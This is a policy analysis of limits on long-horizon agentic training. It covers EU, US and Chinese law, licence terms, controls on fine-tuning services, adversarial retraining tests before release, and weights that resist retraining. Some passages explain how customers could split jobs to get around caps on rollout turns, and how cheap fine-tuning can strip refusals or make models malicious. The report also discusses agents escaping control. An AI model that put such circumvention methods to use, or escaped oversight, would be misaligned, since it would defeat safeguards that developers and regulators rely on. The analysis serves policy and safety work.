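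Training tasks allow a rough comparison of developers' care. The academic Tmax team started with a much higher share of faulty tasks than Anthropic found in its April review, but it repaired them before training, whereas Anthropic's faulty tasks had already reached production. An outside team that starts with poor tasks but checks them thoroughly can end up with better ones than a large company whose reviewers dismiss correct warnings.

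Expected harm depends on an agent's ability as well as its developer's care. A leading developer's agent can do more damage when it fails, so its expected harm could exceed that of a less careful company's agent doing the same work. In that case, restraint by the leader would reduce expected harm even if every customer switched to the less careful company.

### Where OpenAI's fine-tuning customers went

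OpenAI's decision to close its self-serve fine-tuning platform by January 2027 will partly test whether withholding training moves the work elsewhere. If customers respond by retraining open models, that would suggest outsiders can quickly replace a service that a large developer withdraws. The notice that OpenAI added to its reinforcement fine-tuning guide gives no reason for the closure. A customer guessed in the OpenAI forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that the company wanted to save money. Another complained in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the service had already become narrow, offering reinforcement learning only for o4-mini.

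Nobody has published a count of where the customers went. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells AI monitoring software, argues that they had already split into two groups. In his account, published by Tessl, a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition train models more than ever, with their own specialists and chips, while everyone else has stopped fine-tuning and works on the prompts, tools and tests around the models.

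If Voss is right, most customers who lose a training service don't replace it, and those that do are mainly a small number of capable companies. However, OpenAI's customers can give up fine-tuning because its newer models already work well as agents. A company that withheld agentic training would be withdrawing those agents too, so its customers would have a much stronger reason to look elsewhere. Cognition isn't a clear example of a customer that moved, since it was training open models as well as using OpenAI's restricted agent programme.

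### A lone pledge, a joint pledge and a binding rule

How much these findings matter depends on who accepts the limit.

| Finding | One developer pledges | Several firms pledge | A binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside trainers can start from Kimi, GLM or Qwen | They carry on as before, and some of the developer's customers move to their agents | The pledge slows them only if Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba take part | A rule in one country leaves foreign models available unless it also covers retraining or hosting |
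| Open models trail by months | Outsiders lose a few months at most | The delay lasts until a firm outside the pledge catches up | Outsiders still have today's weights, but new starting points stop improving if the rule covers every major developer |
| Open agents can supply training data | Outsiders can use them to prepare the untrained model | Published transcripts remain, but members add no stronger ones | The rule would have to cover copying as well as reward |
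| Outside trainers' safety tests are narrow | Customers who switch may get agents that nobody has tested for loss of control | Members could agree on common tests, but other trainers could ignore them | Regulators could require the same tests from everyone |
| Leading developers have had serious incidents | Holding back removes one real source of danger | Holding back removes several, including the most capable | The rule removes the same danger and leaves fewer places for it to move |

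The displacement argument is most persuasive against a developer that makes the pledge alone and whose customers can easily switch. Even that developer has a partial answer, because it can withhold outcome reward on long tasks and still do alignment training. It could include something like OpenAI's beneficial-trait training in the model it publishes, so that outsiders who added agentic training would start from a model with some safety work. Nobody has tested whether the good conduct this training instills would survive outcome training on day-long tasks.

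A legally binding rule against agentic training would leave fewer developers doing it, but those willing to break the law would probably be among the least careful. If the rule stopped 95% of the training that would otherwise move to other developers, it would still reduce expected harm as long as the remaining agents were less than 20 times as dangerous as those a careful developer would have trained.

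## What current law asks of those who retrain a model

A binding rule against agentic training would be new. EU law requires some developers to document what a model is designed to optimise for, and California law counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning towards a threshold. Neither law forbids outcome reward or limits how long a training task may run. Both laws put most duties on the company that carried out the largest training run, and another company that retrains the resulting model often has none of those duties.

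### Providers in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content, keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information about the model to companies that build on it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the last two duties unless the model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

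The Act comes closest to regulating training objectives in its documentation requirements. Annex XI, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to describe their training methods, the reasons for their main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A provider that used outcome reward on day-long tasks would have to record this but would not need permission.

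The Act does not settle when someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses computation as an indication of such a change, so a modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it does not.

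A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on all the duties that come with that status. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not have foreseen how such a large modification would change the risks.

### A six-day run under the one-third test

The Commission's simplest formula for training computation is

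C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak operations per second of each chip and U the share of that peak actually used. DeepSWE, built on Qwen3-32B, trained on 64 H100 chips for six days, or 518,400 seconds. The Commission puts an H100's peak at 989 trillion operations per second, close to 10¹⁵. At full use, the run took about 3.3 × 10²² operations.

Another of the Commission's formulas gives an estimate of the original model's computation: six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Alibaba has reported pretraining the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.9 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with 32 billion parameters.

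| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold | DeepSWE's run as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to estimate its computation, as with Qwen3-32B | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1.4% |
| Too little, but the model has systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | about 1% |
| Too little, and the model does not have systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² | about 99% |

The same run could thus be trivial or borderline, depending on what the original developer published. An outsider who can estimate Qwen3-32B's computation may do about 70 times as much retraining as one who cannot. The DeepSWE team's chips probably did not always run at their peak. If they averaged 50% of it, as the Commission assumes in its examples, all three shares would halve.

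It is also unclear whether rollouts count. For an ordinary model, the Commission counts only computation that contributes directly to updating the parameters. Rollouts may have taken three-quarters of DeepSWE's chip time, and without them the run would amount to about a quarter of even the lowest threshold. For models with systemic risk, the Commission counts everything that adds to the model's capabilities, including generating private synthetic data that the developer later discards, so rollouts probably count there. Developers may leave out computation used to train a separate reward model, and this is the guidelines' only mention of rewards.

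Copying another agent adds even less to the total. The computation used to train that agent does not count, and neither does the computation used to generate publicly available transcripts, such as those Raoof and colleagues released.

### Retrainers who would cross the line

The Commission expected few modifiers to meet the test in 2025, which is understandable given Heim and Koessler's figures for fine-tuning. Cursor, however, estimates that it used about three times as much computation on Composer 2 as Moonshot used on the original model, which is nine times the threshold, and about 17 times the threshold on Composer 2.5. On these figures, Cursor is the provider of both models if it offers them in the EU.

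Cursor might also be the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission counts the computation used to produce a developer's starting weights toward the new model's total, so if Moonshot used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to produce the weights Cursor started from, Composer 2's total would exceed 10²⁵.

INTELLECT-3 is harder to classify. Prime Intellect's chips could have performed just under 3 × 10²⁴ operations over the whole project, much of it in trial runs that would not count. If Prime Intellect could estimate how much compute Z.ai had used to train the base model, the classification would depend on that estimate. If it could not, even a tenth of the project's maximum would be about eight times the threshold for a model without systemic risk.

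### Changes below the threshold

Most retraining falls below the one-third compute threshold. The law firm Orrick notes in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that such a modified model complies. Orrick argues that this leaves the original provider responsible for changes it did not make, unless the modifier markets the result under its own name or trademark. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider anything, so a provider of open weights may never learn that the modified model exists.

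Computation is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* argues that downstream companies may struggle to measure it and that modifications needing little of it can still change a model's risks considerably. The evidence on retraining supports the second point. DeepSWE's training nearly doubled the starting model's score with about 0.5% of the computation used to train that model, and Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly malicious with 6,000 examples. The Commission allows for exceptions to its test, and its guidelines are not binding on the courts, so it could treat a modification that used little computation as significant. But it has told companies that fine-tuners become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

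When a customer retrains a model through the developer's own service, the Commission looks at who controls the weights to decide who modified the model. OpenAI kept the weights of the agents that its selected customers trained, which suggests that OpenAI would count as the modifier even though the customers wrote the rewards. Tinker's customers can download the weights they train, so it is less clear who the modifier would be.

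The EU also regulates finished systems. The European Commission applies the Act's ordinary rules to AI agents, and it can designate a model as having systemic risk partly because of its autonomy or tool use. The Commission could use this power on a retrained agent that falls below every computing threshold, but only after learning of it. The Act's chapter on models does not apply to a model developed and used solely for scientific research. A model used inside a company counts as on the market if the company needs it to serve customers or if its use affects people's rights.

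### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left the power to fine in place, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

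Some of the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and reportedly went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to Mondaq, the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them mainly retrain other companies' models.

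A newer ban addresses later modification more directly. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company breaks this rule if the system's purpose is to produce such output, or if such output is reasonably foreseeable "without significant technical modification" and the safeguards are inadequate. The second test therefore does not make a developer liable for what a third party achieves by substantial retraining. The EU has not applied this approach to agents that escape control.

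### American states and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates developers of "frontier models", meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 2 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would cross the threshold.

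The Act defines a frontier developer by the computing power a person has used, or intends to use, on the model. Someone other than the original developer who repeated DeepSWE's run on a frontier model would use about 0.03% of 10²⁶ operations, and so would probably not become a frontier developer, even though the model would be at least as capable as before.

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. The largest must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in using their models internally. Those risks include a model evading the control of its developer or user, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The law covers the danger that worries supporters of training-objective limits, but it lets developers choose how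 they train.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated retraining differently. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it a stricter version of SB 53. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Under its final text, a copy of a covered model that an outsider fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have remained a "derivative" of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that derivatives also did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outsider who used at least that much computation, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

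DeepSWE's run would have been about 0.1% of that amount. If its starting model had been large enough for the bill to cover, the original developer would have remained responsible for the retrained agent. Developers who published weights would then have faced a legal risk that depended on what others could do with those weights. The bill would have given developers a reason to test what their models could become after outcome training, though it would not have prohibited any form of reward.

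New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, an April 2026 Mondaq article. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the 2025 bill counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That wording would have made it hard to blame a developer for an agent that someone else had retrained.

At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that downloads and retrains a signatory's model has made no commitments under the accord.

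### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since 2023, can apply to a fine-tuned model once someone offers it to the public in China. They require the provider to use data and base models from lawful sources, for both pretraining and later training. They do not cover a company that retrains a model without offering it to the public there. The measures concern the service's content and data, not the reward used in training.

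### Licences and service terms

A developer can impose by contract what the law does not require. Orrick suggests that providers make licensees report their fine-tuning, pay for any fines they cause, and accept audits and limits on the kinds of modifications they make. Those limits could include a ban on outcome reward for long tasks. Such a ban would work best with a business partner, as Cursor was for Moonshot.

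In the EU, a licence clause that bans a training method could be a disadvantage for an open model. To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a licence must let anyone modify the model without restriction. The Commission accepts proportionate safety terms, but describes them as limits on dangerous uses, so this clause would probably disqualify the licence. The developer would then have to keep the documentation that open-source providers can skip. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for these exemptions anyway, so the developers of the strongest open models would not lose them by adding the clause.

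A developer can enforce a licence only if it notices a breach. Moonshot's licence for its Kimi K2 models allows modification but requires the largest commercial users to display the model's name. Yet it was a leftover internal name that revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. A breach of a ban on outcome training would be harder to prove, because the finished weights contain no record of the rewards. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which matters if the developer has no contract with the person who retrained them.

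Fine-tuning services can enforce their terms more easily because they run the training and can suspend the customer. But suspension comes too late if the customer has already downloaded the model.

### What a third party could lawfully do today

A start-up in the EU could download Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba published under a licence that allows modification and commercial use. It could rent chips, write a few thousand day-long software tasks with hidden tests, and reward the model only when the tests pass. If the start-up ran as many rollouts as the DeepSWE team, each a million tokens long, the training would take about 5 × 10²³ operations with the chips fully used. This is about 22% of the threshold for Qwen3-32B, even if the compute used for rollouts counts towards it.

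The start-up would have no duties as a model provider under the Commission's test and would not need to notify anyone before training the model. It could sell the agent in California and remain far below SB 53's threshold. It would still have to tell EU users that they were dealing with an AI system, and would be wise to record its computation in case later training took the total past the one-third threshold. If it sold the agent for screening job applicants or judging creditworthiness, the EU's stricter rules for high-risk systems, including requirements for testing and human oversight, would apply from 2 December 2027.

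## Conditions on releasing weights and fine-tuning access

The start-up that retrains Qwen3-32B for day-long jobs would not need anyone's permission. A developer that accepts a limit on training objectives and wants it to hold after release therefore has to set its own conditions, starting with how it releases the model.

| Form of release | Long-horizon training open to outsiders | Can the developer withdraw access? |
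|---|---|---|
| Pretrained weights | Any, but from a model that fails at nearly every long task | No |
| Chat-model weights | Any, from a model that already follows instructions and may use tools | No |
| Fine-tuning service that accepts any reward | Outcome reward on tasks as long as the service allows | Yes, unless customers can download the result |
| Fine-tuning service with approved graders | Only what the approved graders can score, which may be single answers | Yes, unless customers can download the result |
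| Use only | None on this model, but customers can record its work and train another model to copy it | Yes, but the recordings remain |

Outsiders are equally free to retrain pretrained weights and chat-model weights, but the risks differ. A pretrained model is harder to turn into an agent, but the resulting agent has had no alignment training. A chat model is easier to turn into an agent because it can follow instructions, but it has had some alignment training.

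A developer can also move through these forms in stages. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners for testing, then to a wider group, and published the weights last. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) suggests monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders as possible stages. For a developer worried about agency, hosted fine-tuning is the most informative of these, because it lets the developer see how far real customers can push the model while it can still stop them.

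### Retraining the model before release

Nobody can tell from a model's weights how much agency an outsider could add. The developer can find out before releasing the weights by giving a copy of the model as much outcome training as an outsider could afford. It would then release the weights only if the copy stayed below a set level of agency.

The level has to cover both what the model can do and what it tends to do. A developer might require, for example, that the retrained copy complete no more than 10% of unseen tasks that take a professional a day, and that it step outside its assigned task no more often than the original did. The developer should set these numbers before the test, because a company that has spent millions on a model has a strong reason to find the result acceptable.

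The test should include the low-resource methods that outsiders use, such as training the model to imitate published agent transcripts before any reinforcement learning, improving the software around it, and rewarding single turns. Without these methods, the test would be too easy to pass.

This test itself breaks the limit, because the developer has to build a long-horizon agent to find out whether others could. The limit would need to exempt copies that the developer keeps in a sealed environment and deletes afterwards. The developer can reduce the danger by measuring the copy during training and stopping once it passes the set level, so that only models that stay below that level would receive the full amount of training.

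A developer that has kept to its limit on training objectives for years may be bad at the kind of training it has avoided. If its engineers get poor results, the model will look safer than it is. An outside team that trains agents professionally would give a more reliable assessment of the model's safety.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did something similar before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, but it was looking for dangerous knowledge and hacking skill instead of agency. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could do a great deal of extra training but not build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers played this attacker, using OpenAI's own training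 system on the larger of the two models, gpt-oss-120b.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to answer expert questions with the help of a web browser. For hacking, they used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools, and the researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions.

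The retrained model improved substantially in biology, partly because it no longer refused, but it scored below OpenAI's closed o3 model on most biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of dangerous capability. The retrained model improved only slightly at hacking, and chance could explain the gain. Without hints, every model failed every time on five simulated networks that required a longer series of steps. Supervised fine-tuning and extra attempts at each step added no more than four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones.

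Most of the model's failures on hacking tasks had little to do with hacking skill. It wasted time on slow commands, struggled with its tools, and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that the extra training left these faults in place, since gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning for agent work. The study is therefore a good precedent for the method but a poor guide to how much it would improve a model released under a training-objective limit. Such a model would not have had that earlier training, so the first million dollars an outsider spent on training it might improve it far more.

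Wallace and colleagues also did not test the model's ability to improve AI systems, the category in OpenAI's framework closest to agency. They judged gpt-oss to be far from the High level in that category and thought a little extra fine-tuning was unlikely to raise such abilities much. For a developer that relies on a training-objective limit, that second judgment is the main assumption to check.

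According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR (2025) reviewed the method externally under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, while METR counted eight. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI would not publish its criteria for the High level, although the company said it had registered thresholds internally. Outsiders cannot check whether a developer followed a release rule if its threshold is secret.

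### Tests by other developers

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) list retraining tests among the tools that need more research. They knew of no frontier open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the worst-case abilities of its model Inkling. Four outside organisations also tested the model, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. But the *Inkling Model Card* (2026) does not mention retraining the model for the tests of agency, deception and sabotage, so the company apparently did not test how retraining affects the risk of loss of control.

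Tse and colleagues say that worst-case testing with adversarial fine-tuning is necessary before any open-weight release. They sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should hold back a red one. They also argue for a lower danger threshold for open weights than for closed models, since the developer cannot add controls later.

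They leave loss of control out of their analysis of how release changes risk because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. This is reasonable for a model that its developer has already trained as an agent, since the danger exists under open or closed release. It does not fit a model whose developer has withheld that training, because release lets others add it.

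### How large the test budget should be

Published weights last indefinitely, and retraining gets cheaper. A test that matches what outsiders can afford on the day of release will therefore soon be too small. If B is an outsider's budget today, h the time in which the cost of a given result halves, and T the time for which the model remains worth retraining, the test budget should be

B × 2^(T/h).

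Suppose that costs halve every six months and the model stays useful for two years. Costs then halve four times, so by the end an outsider's money buys 16 times as much training as it does today, and the developer must spend 16 times today's outsider budget. The factor would be 64 if costs halved every four months and 4 if they halved once a year. If outsiders also doubled their spending every year, the factor of 16 would rise to 64.

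The choice of outsider matters as much as the factor. The table applies the illustration to three budgets, with chips at $2 an hour.

| Outsider | Today's computing budget | Test budget |
|---|---|---|
| One machine with eight chips for a week | about $2,700 | about $43,000 |
| DeepSWE's final run | about $18,400 | about $295,000 |
| INTELLECT-3, the whole two-month project | about $1.5 million | about $24 million |

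Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced actors with as much money and skill as a developer. The budget should match that of the best-funded outsider likely to publish the retrained model, because everyone else can then download it. METR noted that OpenAI had ruled this case out of scope, and gave the example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and releases the weights for others to use further. Successive outsiders can also build on one another's work, and their budgets then add up.

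The developer need not use more computation for testing than an outsider would need to build an equally capable model from scratch, because withholding the original achieves little against anyone with that much. For Qwen3-32B, 16 runs the size of DeepSWE's would take about 8% of the computation that Alibaba used for pretraining, well under this limit.

$24 million is about an eighth of one percent of OpenAI's projected computing budget for research in 2026. Even $295,000 would be too much for a university group that publishes small models. A fair rule could exempt models that are clearly weaker than ones already public, which would cover most academic releases.

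Developers might save money by testing at one, two and four times today's training budget and extrapolating to larger budgets. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists as an open problem whether results at low training budgets can predict how safeguards and dangerous abilities change at higher ones. The company offers researchers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits to work on such questions. Until someone answers this one, extrapolation is risky because changes in a model's dispositions can appear abruptly late in training.

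### Controls on fine-tuning services

A service can enforce a training-objective limit in software, for example by capping the number of turns in a rollout. It would also need to cap elapsed time, because a single command can start a program that runs overnight.

Customers could still get around both caps by dividing the work. Suppose a job takes 200 tool calls and the service allows 20 per rollout. The customer could split the job into ten rollouts, start each one from the files that the previous one left behind, and give all ten the score for the finished job. Every rollout would stay within the cap, but the reward would still depend on all 200 calls. To prevent this, the operator has to limit each grader to the rollout it is scoring.

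That is possible only if the grader runs on the operator's machines, which it did not in OpenAI's restricted programme for agents. In its general service, OpenAI had customers assemble graders from types it supplied, such as one that checks for an exact string and one that asks another model for a score. Someone has to review the customer's criteria as well as the type of grader, because a model used as a grader applies whatever criteria the customer writes. They have to repeat the review whenever the customer changes the criteria.

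Identity checks let an operator add up a customer's jobs and notice when several accounts belong to the same company. They work best for a closed model, which customers can retrain only through its developer or a cloud partner. But a customer retraining an open model can move a half-trained copy from one host to another. Tse and colleagues expect the platforms that distribute open models to handle identity checks and monitoring, but note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

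Monitoring reduces customers' privacy because an operator that reads rollouts will see their code and documents. Some hosts attract regulated businesses by promising to keep little of this data. An automated check for signs of escape attempts or unusually long chains of linked jobs would expose less than human review.

Even a service with all these controls restricts only the reward. For example, PivotRL's single-turn rewards would satisfy any cap on turns. An operator that keeps the weights can do better by testing each finished model for agency before the customer can use it, and again after every further round of training. It would be testing the result of the training instead of guessing what outsiders might do in two years.

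### Weights that resist retraining

Deciding whether to release weights would be easier if outsiders could use them but not turn them into agents. Researchers have tried for several years to make weights resist unwanted training, with limited success. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make undoing it expensive.

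*A Few Steps Further* (2026) formalises the problem. The attacker has the weights and chooses the data, the training objective and the number of updates. Harmful loss measures how poorly the model predicts answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss measures how poorly it does on general tasks. The attacker needs both to be low, so a defence succeeds if it keeps harmful loss high or if the model stops being useful once harmful loss falls. According to the paper's subtitle, these defences "erode under continued training".

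*Gradient Immunity* (2026) studies a compromise in which the developer protects a small part of the weights that matters for safety, for instance by freezing or encrypting it, and leaves the rest open for outsiders to fine-tune. The analysis excludes attackers who remove, bypass or replace the protected part, on the grounds that this would require much more effort than ordinary fine-tuning. A test with a large budget would have to imitate those attackers.

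These defences protect refusals or remove hazardous knowledge, and none targets agency. They would be difficult to adapt because they depend on telling harmful training data from useful data, and the training that prepares an agent for day-long work consists of ordinary jobs such as repairing software. A defence that ruined the model whenever anyone trained it on long jobs might suit a developer that wanted to enforce its limit. But outsiders could train on short jobs instead, since reducing errors per step also lets a model finish longer tasks.

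Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) uses "hardening" in a different sense, to mean training NVIDIA's open models to respond better in four areas, including dangerous requests and the profiling of people by religion or origin. One round of reinforcement learning took 27 GPU-hours, cost about $186, and raised the share of profiling requests that the model declined from 8% to 59%. If it costs so little to train a behaviour into a model, an outsider may be able to remove it just as cheaply.

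Leaving material out of the pretraining data is more promising. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, because outsiders cannot reactivate something the model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that it works for whole fields of science but not for simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. They add that nobody knows whether it works for skills closely tied to useful ones. OpenAI roughly halved the biology data in gpt-oss's pretraining and found no clear effect on its biology scores.

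A developer that wanted to limit a model's agency could leave transcripts of agents at work out of its training data. Judging by the AliceAI comparison, this would make it harder for outsiders to train the model as an agent, but not for long, because they can add such transcripts themselves from published collections. Withholding data works better for rare laboratory knowledge than for material anyone can download.

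Two other ideas are at an early stage. Researchers have trained small models that keep certain abilities in separate modules, which the developer can leave out of the published version. Others are working on encryption that would let people run or modify a model only with authorisation. According to Tse and colleagues, nobody has demonstrated either at the scale of a frontier model.

Developers can at least make modified copies easier to recognise. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before trusting downloaded weights. A developer could attach its test results to the signed file, and any retraining would invalidate the signature. Buyers would know that the test no longer applied, but could still use the model.

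### Models that are already public

Judged by marginal risk, a strict limit on agency makes little sense for a model weaker than models that people can already download, such as Kimi K3. This also applies to small models. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, and Meta had already used reinforcement learning to train it for agent work.

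The pre-release test can account for this if the developer gives its own model and the best public one the same retraining. The developer would then release its model if it ended up no more than slightly ahead. OpenAI did only part of this, because it retrained gpt-oss but not the competing models, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

Small margins add up, however. If ten releases in a row each exceeded the previous best by 5%, the last would be 63% ahead of the starting point. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual advance and recommend also weighing absolute risk. A developer could measure the margin against the best model as of a fixed date instead of the latest release, and set an absolute limit for all releases.

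Service controls avoid this objection only for closed models that are clearly better than the open ones, because otherwise customers who dislike the controls can train an open model instead. Making a new model tamper-resistant does not stop people from fine-tuning models that have already been released.

### Releases from other countries

If one country required the test, developers elsewhere could still release models without it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has argued that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective. A government could require companies that host or sell foreign models in its market to test them, but this would not cover people who run downloaded weights privately.

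A comparative test holds up better than an absolute one here because it includes foreign models in the baseline. But it would let the most permissive country set the standard for everyone. To keep an absolute level, the main countries developing AI models would have to agree on one. Z.ai's framework with Concordia AI is a hopeful sign, since a leading Chinese developer has endorsed retraining tests and staged its own release. But the framework is voluntary, and common tests would have to cover loss of control, which the framework's analysis of open release omits.

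### Theft

Someone who steals the weights of a closed model faces no caps, graders or identity checks. Controls on services and a decision not to publish the weights therefore work only if the developer keeps the weights secure.

The training-objective limit does better against theft, because a thief gets only the training the developer gave the model. The developer could run the retraining test on every strong model it finishes, including those it does not plan to publish, and use the results to decide how much security each one needs. The test's budget should be larger than for a public release, because anyone able to steal from a leading developer probably has money and skilled staff. The retrained copies would be the most attractive to steal, which is another reason to delete them.

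### Falling costs and outdated thresholds

A threshold set at a fixed amount of computation gets weaker every time training becomes more efficient. The budget rule accounts for this, but only as well as the developer can forecast the efficiency gains. If a developer tested at 16 times today's budget and costs then halved every four months instead of six, outsiders would be able to match the test after 16 months instead of two years. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if a published model later turns out to belong in the red zone, the only remaining responses, such as action by hosting platforms, are outside the developer's control.

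The operator of a fine-tuning service can correct such mistakes. It can repeat the test every few months at current prices, then tighten the caps or close the service to new jobs. A developer that runs a service can therefore rely on its best estimate of how fast costs will fall, while one that publishes weights should assume the fastest fall it considers plausible. The operator can also relax its rules when defences improve, and Thinking Machines Lab expects some models held back today to become safe enough to publish.
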